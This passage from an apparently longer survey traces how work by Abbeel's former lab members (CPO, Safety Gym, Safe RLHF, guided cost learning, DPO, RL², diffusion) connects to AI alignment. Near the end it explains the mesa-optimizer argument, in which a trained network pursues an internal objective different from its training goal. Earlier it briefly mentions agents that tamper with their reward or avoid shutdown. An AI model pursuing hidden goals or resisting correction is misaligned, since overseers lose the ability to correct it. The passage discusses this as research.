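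There was no lava on the test maps, so the lava entry in φ is zero. Candidates that give lava a weight of −10, 0 or +10 therefore explain Alice's reward equally well. The robot has learned a good deal about grass but is as unsure about lava as it was at the start. It then draws a sample of candidates and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward across them, which means it goes round the lava if one of them penalises lava heavily.

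The researchers tested this on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. In the two simpler versions, the robot could identify terrain directly. One of these tested the case where the designer had simply overlooked lava. In the other, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava, and one of them gave the same reading as for the target. In the two harder versions, the robot received only 50 noisy numbers for each cell, and the designer had no lava detector.

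The robot that treated the reward as evidence entered lava less often than the one that took it literally. It avoided lava reliably in the simple versions and did about as well when the designer fitted a reward directly to the noisy numbers. All the methods did poorly when a classifier first sorted each cell into grass, dirt or target, because the classifier often labeled at least one lava cell as the target.

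The experiments used tiny maps and rewards that were weighted sums, and no real person designed any of the rewards. Cautious planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed this idea with a system that asks the designer to compare possible reward functions.

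### Constrained policy optimization

In Achiam's approach, the designer measures harm separately, as a cost, and sets a limit on it, so the agent doesn't have to infer what the designer meant. Mathematicians had studied such problems for decades, but *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first method for training neural-network policies that aimed to respect the limit throughout training. Abbeel was one of the paper's four authors, all of them at Berkeley.

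Constrained policy optimization (CPO) adds a line to Schulman's TRPO. At each update it solves

maximise the average of A(s, a)

subject to: current cost + estimated change in cost ≤ d

and: average KL(π_new, π_old) ≤ δ

A is the advantage, d is the cost limit and δ is the size of the trust region. The trust region matters for safety as well as reward, because the estimated change in cost is accurate only near the old policy. If the policy already exceeds the limit and no step within the trust region would bring it back, CPO sets the reward aside and takes the step that lowers the cost fastest.

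Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit:

cost ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

Here γ is the discount on later costs, and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any situation. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 times ε, so the guarantee is very loose. As with TRPO, the evidence that the method works in practice comes from experiments.

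In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. In another, they collected apples and avoided bombs. CPO kept violations close to the allowed limit in every test. The main alternative, primal-dual optimization, which adjusts a penalty gradually during training, often overshot the limit. With a four-legged "ant" robot, violations jumped once the robot learned to run, faster than the penalty could rise. A fixed penalty did even worse. At a strength of 1 the ant ignored the zone, and at 5 it never learned to earn any reward. With CPO, the designer sets a limit and doesn't have to guess a penalty strength.

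### Safety Gym

Achiam's own method did poorly in his next large test. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated environments. They combined three kinds of robot, three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two levels of clutter. The layout changed in every episode, so a robot could not memorise a safe route. The benchmark counted the steps on which a robot did something unsafe, such as touching a fragile vase.

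They compared CPO with Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, which maximise

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

and raise λ while the cost is above the limit. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains this with a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision: the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it. The scores below are averages over all 18 environments, with ordinary PPO set to 1.

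| Method | Reward | Cost above limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

CPO kept more of the reward but went well over the limit. The Lagrangian methods almost met the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. Ray and colleagues ranked any policy that broke the limit below any that kept to it, so the simpler Lagrangian methods ranked above CPO. OpenAI acknowledged that this overturned an earlier result in the field.

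Ray and colleagues also answered the more basic criticism that constraints only move the alignment problem, because somebody still has to write the cost function and may get it wrong. They replied that a system can learn costs from human judgements, as it can rewards, and that costs should transfer better between tasks. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. They offered this as a conjecture, and Safety Gym did not test it.

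*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later gave theoretical support for keeping safety separate. It proves that no single reward can satisfy all five standard criteria for accepting correction, across a class of environments in which an agent can be shut down or can tamper with its own reward. It proposes using separate safety objectives that always take priority over the task.

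### Cost limits in language models

Language models made the conflict between two goals easy to see, since the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may be a harmful one. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split the usual reward model in two. Labellers judged helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and one network learned a reward r from the first set of judgements while another learned a cost c from the second. PPO then trained the language model to maximise average reward with average cost below a limit d, using the score

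r − λ(c − d).

Suppose d is 0. A helpful but harmful answer has r = 3 and c = 2, and a cautious answer has r = 1 and c = −1. With λ = 0.5, they score 2 and 1.5, so training favours the harmful answer. If the average cost stays above the limit, λ rises. At λ = 1, the scores are 1 and 2, so training favours the cautious answer.

Safe RLHF is directly linked to Achiam's work. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) identifies Safe RLHF's training method as PPO-Lagrangian and cites the Safety Gym paper for it. Safe RLHF therefore uses the simple method that had outperformed CPO, running on Schulman's PPO, rather than CPO itself. It also learns its costs from people, as Ray and colleagues had suggested, so it depends on human judgement as much as Hadfield-Menell's methods do.

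*BeaverTails* (2023) reported an early test of the method on Alpaca-7B, a small open language model. Cost scores fell and reward scores rose. But both scores came from fixed learned models, and Gao and colleagues had shown that such scores can drift far from the judgement they stand in for.

A limit on average cost also permits rare, serious harm. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and ten have a cost of +9, the average is 0. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors that address this. HC-RLHF requires high statistical confidence that the model is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. Achiam's ant is a good reason to check how sensitive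 such a method is to the size of the penalty. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the two-model approach to systems that also take images.

### Hadfield-Menell at MIT

Hadfield-Menell joined the MIT faculty after finishing his thesis in 2021, and leads the Algorithmic Alignment Group there. In 2023 he was the senior author of *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Stephen Casper, Xander Davies and colleagues. They looked for weaknesses in the human feedback, the reward model and the trained policy, and separated those that better RLHF could fix from those that need a different approach. The second group includes people's inability to judge work on very hard tasks and the difficulty of using a single reward function to represent people who disagree with each other. Errors in human judgment are also a problem in the off-switch game, where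 the robot has less reason to defer to a human who makes more mistakes.

In the survey, Casper and colleagues wanted developers to combine RLHF with other safeguards rather than abandon it, and to disclose more about how they use it. The group has since worked more on outside scrutiny of AI companies. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that auditors need to examine a model's internal workings and documentation as well as query it. Hadfield-Menell also co-wrote the *AI Agent Index* (2025), which recorded what developers disclose about the safety of their agents.

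### Achiam at OpenAI

Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017, the year he published CPO, and worked there as a safety researcher while completing his doctorate. His 2021 dissertation, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists Abbeel and Shankar Sastry as co-chairs of his committee, so Abbeel was not his only senior mentor at Berkeley.

According to 智东西's *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (2026), Achiam told Elon Musk in 2018 that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would sacrifice safety. Musk called him a jackass, and colleagues later gave him a golden donkey trophy. Achiam described the exchange in court in 2026, when he testified for OpenAI in Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman.

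Achiam's later jobs involved less work on algorithms. From September 2024 he led OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which had seven employees when the company broke it up, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* describes much of the team's work as explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public. As chief futurist from February 2026, he studied how AI might reshape society and how institutions could prepare. He called the role new and experimental.

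Achiam left OpenAI on 24 July 2026. 吕 presented his exit as part of a loss of safety staff while the company turned towards commerce, and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed it alongside that of Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Achiam himself said that no specific event had prompted the decision and that he had been considering it for a long time. He thought he could pursue the same mission outside a frontier laboratory now that the world knew what AI could become. He remained hopeful about a peaceful and far more prosperous future, and did not say where he would work next.

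## Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine, Rocky Duan and Jonathan Ho: general methods that alignment researchers took up

Unlike Hadfield-Menell and Achiam, who set out to work on safety, Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine, Rocky Duan and Jonathan Ho were mostly trying to make robots learn faster or models generate better images. Alignment researchers later found uses for some of their results. The clearest case is direct preference optimization, which Finn's group at Stanford developed after she left Abbeel's lab. Ho's best-known work, on image generation, has little to do with alignment.

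### Guided cost learning

Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning needed a person to choose the features that might matter. It also had to solve a full RL problem every time it updated the reward estimate, which is feasible for a simulated car but not for a robot arm whose physics nobody has modelled. Finn, Levine and Abbeel removed both requirements in *Guided Cost Learning* (2016). They trained a neural network to calculate the cost of a movement, where a cost is a reward with the sign reversed.

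They started from the noisily rational model:

P(movement) = exp(−cost) / Z

Z, the normalising term, is the sum of exp(−cost) over every movement the robot could make. Training has to account for Z because lowering the cost of the demonstrations has no effect if the cost of every other movement falls by the same amount. But a robot arm has far too many possible movements to sum over.

The usual solution is to estimate Z by sampling movements from a known distribution q and averaging exp(−cost)/q. The estimate is poor if q rarely produces low-cost movements. Suppose there are 1,000 possible movements, of which ten cost 0 and the rest cost 10. Z is then about 10. A random sample of 20 movements will miss all ten good ones 82% of the time, and the estimate will then be about 0.05, which is 200 times too low.

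Guided cost learning gets its samples from the policy it is training:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and record the movements.
2. Update the cost network to make the demonstrations more probable, using all the recorded movements to estimate Z.
3. Improve the policy under the new cost, with a KL limit on how far it can change, and go back to step 1.

As the policy improves, it makes more low-cost movements, which contribute most to Z. The policy update in step 3 came from Levine and Abbeel's 2014 method for robots with unknown physics.

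A flexible network can fit a few demonstrations with many wrong cost functions. Finn and her coauthors therefore penalised costs that changed abruptly and costs that rose during a demonstration. The second penalty assumes that the demonstrator makes steady progress towards a goal, so it suits placing a plate better than stirring a pot.

They tested the method on a PR2 robot, guiding its arm by hand to give 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks. In the first, the robot had to put a plate gently into a slot in a dish rack. When the researchers wrote a cost function for this task themselves, the robot moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. In the second, it had to pour almonds into a cup that it located by camera. The table gives the success rates.

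| Task | Earlier method, with fixed sampling | Policy trained together with the cost | New policy trained on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a plate | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 10% | 85% | 34% |

With a simpler cost function in place of the neural network, the robot never succeeded at pouring. The right-hand column matters most for alignment. If the network had learned what makes pouring successful in general, it should have been possible to train a new policy with it when the cup moved. The drop to 34% suggests that the cost was accurate only near the movements used to train it. Finn and colleagues pointed out that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That is enough for pouring almonds, but it doesn't help someone who wants to reuse the inferred reward as a description of what people want.

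### The connection to Paul Christiano

Later that year Finn, Levine and Abbeel wrote *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) with Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning rewards from human comparisons. Their paper showed that guided cost learning is mathematically equivalent to a kind of generative adversarial network (GAN).

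A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces samples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. If a sample has probability p in the real data and q under the generator, the best possible discriminator gives it a p/(p + q) chance of being real. A sample that is three times as likely in the real data as under the generator gets 75%.

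The probability density of the demonstrations, p, is unknown, so Finn, Christiano and their coauthors replaced it with exp(−cost)/Z. Training the discriminator then fits the cost function. The generator is the policy, and training it to fool the discriminator is the same as training it to lower the cost while keeping its behaviour varied. This equivalence requires calculating the generator's probability density, q, which is possible for many policies but not for a typical image generator.

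The result helps explain why learning a reward can work better than copying actions. A copying model too simple to represent everything the demonstrator does will spread its probability widely, including over behaviour between two sensible options. If a driver sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, such a model may steer down the middle. Adversarial training tends to produce a narrower range of realistic behaviour.

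The paper credits Finn and Christiano as equal contributors, so the lab did collaborate with an alignment researcher. This does not show that RLHF grew out of that collaboration. Christiano's 2017 method learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations.

In 2016, Ho and Stefano Ermon of Stanford found a related link between GANs and imitation learning. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) explains that they derived the GAN set-up by adding a particular penalty on the reward function, and then trained the policy without recovering the reward. Ho later became one of Abbeel's students, but this work did not come from Abbeel's lab.

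### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to merge the last two stages of RLHF, the reward model and PPO, into one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the InstructGPT objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ].

The derivation has three steps.

**Find the best policy.** For any reward r, the policy that maximises this objective is

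π(y|x) = π_start(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This is because the objective equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the chosen policy and this one. Z(x) does not depend on the choice of policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two policies are identical. The best policy therefore raises the starting model's probabilities for responses with a high reward. With β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.23 higher than another's, the odds of the first over the second are about ten times what they were under the starting model.

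**Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, so nobody can calculate it for a language model. Guided cost learning had to estimate a similar sum over robot movements for the same reason.

**Compare two responses.** The preference formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels:

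P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

m = β log[ π(A|x) / π_start(A|x) ] − β log[ π(B|x) / π_start(B|x) ].

Training adjusts the language model to give high probability to the choices people made, without requiring it to write new responses.

Suppose β is 0.1 and a labeller preferred A to B. Partway through training, A's log-probability has risen by 2 relative to the starting model and B's has fallen by 3. The margin m is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, so the model gives A about a 62% chance of being preferred, up from 50% at the start, when m was 0. Each pair's influence on training is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong choice, which for this pair has dropped from 50% to 38%. The researchers found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

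The margin would also be 0.5 if A's log-probability had fallen by 1 and B's by 6. DPO can therefore improve its prediction while making both responses less likely, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has compared.

### DPO compared with PPO

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. They first trained a model to write positive film reviews, using an automatic classifier as the true reward. At every distance from the starting model, DPO earned more reward than PPO, even when PPO had access to the classifier. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. Human judges comparing DPO's summaries with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. The dialogue test was less informative because the PPO model they tried did no better than a smaller model with no preference training.

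Results from two 2024 studies favoured PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reported that a well-tuned PPO outperformed the other methods in every comparison, on tasks ranging from dialogue to programming contests. Its performance depended partly on settings such as large batches and normalised advantages, so earlier comparisons may have used a weak version of PPO.

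Xu and colleagues also constructed an example of DPO's problem with uncompared responses. A model has three possible answers, A, B and C, and starts with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%. The only data is that someone preferred A to B. DPO's training loss is at its minimum whenever B's probability is zero, so a model that answers A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time minimizes the loss. RLHF with a KL penalty rules this out, because the penalty for giving an answer that the starting model never gives is infinite. A real language model rarely gives any answer a probability of exactly zero, and training might not reach the bad solution even when the loss permits it. But in their small experiment with eight possible responses, DPO raised the probability of one uncompared response from 11% to 23%.

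Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller difference. They trained 13-billion-parameter models with both methods on the same five comparison datasets and tested them on 11 benchmarks. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average, 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. Almost all of its 2.3-point average lead on safety came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers often preferred toxic answers. The data mattered far more than the algorithm. DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets.

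More recent research suggests that the missing reward model is one cause of the gap. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran controlled experiments on methods that repeatedly collect new responses, and concluded that these methods' use of a separate preference model is a key reason they beat DPO. Their own method trains a preference model, then transfers what it learned to the language model. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) addresses a related limit, that DPO learns only from the two responses stored for each prompt, by adding a penalty on the response the starting model would most readily have given.

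DPO remains popular because it is simple and takes relatively little compute. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) calls it one of the most widely used methods of preference-based alignment. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, describes similar methods, including SafeDPO, which adds labels for whether each response is safe. These papers are good evidence that researchers use DPO, but weaker evidence of how companies train their current products.

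### Shared mathematics and actual descent

Guided cost learning and DPO seem related. Finn worked on both, and both use an exponential formula with an intractable normalising term. This overlap alone does not show that she brought the problem from Berkeley and solved it at Stanford.

The DPO paper supports a different account. It takes its formula for the best policy from earlier work. The papers it cites for this do not include guided cost learning or Ziebart's maximum entropy method, but they do include a 2007 paper on robot control by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal and a 2019 paper on advantage-weighted regression that Levine co-wrote after becoming a Berkeley professor. In both papers, a policy learns by imitating past actions, with more weight on the ones that earned more reward. According to the DPO paper's statement of contributions, Archit Sharma started the discussion of using such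 methods in place of PPO, Rafael Rafailov derived the DPO objective, and Eric Mitchell wrote the first working version. Finn, Ermon and Christopher Manning supervised, suggested ideas and experiments, and helped with the writing.

DPO's documented links to Abbeel's former lab members are Finn's supervision, Levine's later research and Schulman's PPO, which DPO was meant to replace. Finn's experience with inverse RL may well have influenced her advice, but the similarity between the equations does not establish that it did. The exponential form is common in statistics, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, derives DPO from the RLHF objective without mentioning robots.

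### RL² and learned optimisation

Duan's most important connection to alignment is through an argument about what happens inside a trained model. In *RL²* (2016), Duan, Schulman and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI wanted agents to learn new tasks quickly. RL systems at the time needed the equivalent of about 40 days of continuous play to master an Atari game, while a person needed about two hours. The team used RL to train a network that could itself learn by trial and error.

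The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one step to the next. At each step it receives the latest observation, its previous action and the reward that followed. It attempts the same task several times and keeps its memory between attempts, but starts with a blank memory when the task changes. TRPO adjusts the network's weights slowly, over many tasks, to increase the total reward across all the attempts at each one. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task only by changing its memory. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nobody has to program the network to explore, because it earns more reward on later attempts if it finds out early how the task works.

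The simplest test used slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. A good player has to try several machines without wasting too many pulls on bad ones. With ten machines and 100 pulls, the trained network won 83.5 times on average, against 82.8 for the Gittins index, a mathematically derived strategy, and 49.9 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it fell behind, with 439 wins against 464 for the Gittins index. A network of the same design matched the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the weakness was in the RL training, not the network's capacity.

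In a second test, the network had to find a target in an unfamiliar maze. Successful searches took an average of 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, although the network sometimes failed to retain the target's location and searched again.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses RL² in an argument about AI systems that develop their own objectives. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser because it searches for good network weights. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every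 door is red could learn to seek either doors or red things, and it would earn the same training rewards in both cases. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, the two objectives would lead it to different places.

They also give a reason why varied training might favour such networks. Suppose training has a fixed budget P for improving performance, and must prepare a network for N situations that each need a different policy. It can spend the budget on separate habits for each situation, or spend some of it, f(x), on an internal search that contributes x in every situation. The total for each situation is

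(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P = 1,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x², then with four situations habits alone give 250, and adding the best amount of internal search raises this only to 251. With 40 situations, habits alone give 25, and adding the best amount of internal search raises this to 35. Internal search becomes more valuable as the number of situations grows. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

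The paper mentions RL² twice. It first cites RL², with other work, as showing that recurrent networks can learn optimisation algorithms, then says that research of this kind "seems the closest to producing mesa-optimizers" of any at the time. It explicitly attributes to Duan's team the claim that the network is really doing RL. It also describes networks that retain memory between episodes as hypothetical, though RL² does retain memory between episodes within each task.

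RL² supports the first half of Hubinger and his coauthors' argument, that training can produce a network that learns for itself, but provides no evidence that such a network might pursue the wrong goal. Duan's team gave the network the reward as an input, tested it on tasks like those used in training, and did not look for a separate objective inside it. The network could also have performed well on slot machines by following learned rules, without any internal search. Hubinger and his coauthors thought that existing systems did not contain dangerous mesa-optimizers and that their own analysis was still speculative.

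The same paper cites Universal Planning Networks, a 2018 system by Abbeel, Levine, Finn and two others, as an example of a network with planning built in. Alignment researchers used several of the lab's systems to illustrate a risk that the systems' designers had not set out to study.

### Denoising diffusion

Ho's best-known paper from the lab is *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020). A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns an image into random noise. In this paper, the process takes 1,000 steps and leaves less than 1% of the original signal. A network takes an image with some amount of noise added and learns to predict that noise. To generate a new image, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

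Other researchers had introduced diffusion models in 2015 but had not obtained high-quality images from them. Ho and his coauthors did so partly by simplifying the training objective. They reported Fréchet inception distance, a statistical measure of how far generated images are from real ones, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their model scored 3.17, compared with 13.51 when trained on the exact mathematical bound instead of the simplified objective. The best earlier score in their comparison, among models that generated images without being given a category label, was 3.26.

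The method is now used well beyond images. Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*, list video, protein design and weather forecasting among its uses. It is probably one of the lab's most influential results for AI in general, but it has little bearing on alignment, since it produces samples that resemble its training data and does not address whether those samples are what anyone wants.

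### Aims and later careers

These papers show more about what the researchers were trying to build than about how they viewed AI risk. Finn, Levine and Abbeel wanted to spare engineers from writing cost functions by hand, and Duan's team wanted faster learning. The DPO paper comes closest to a statement about safety. In it, Rafailov and colleagues argued that a language model picks up people's mistakes as well as their skills, and that developers must control which of these it reproduces for it to be safe. They also asked how over-optimisation, a problem that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured in RLHF, would appear in DPO. They don't say in either passage how likely they think a catastrophe is or what governments should do about it.

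Finn's former students have taken this expertise to several AI companies. The alumni list of her Stanford group, IRIS Lab, places Sharma, Annie Xie and Allan Zhou at Google DeepMind, Mitchell at OpenAI, and Rafailov at Schulman's company, Thinking Machines Lab. Most entries give a general title such as "research scientist", so the list does not show how many of them work on alignment.
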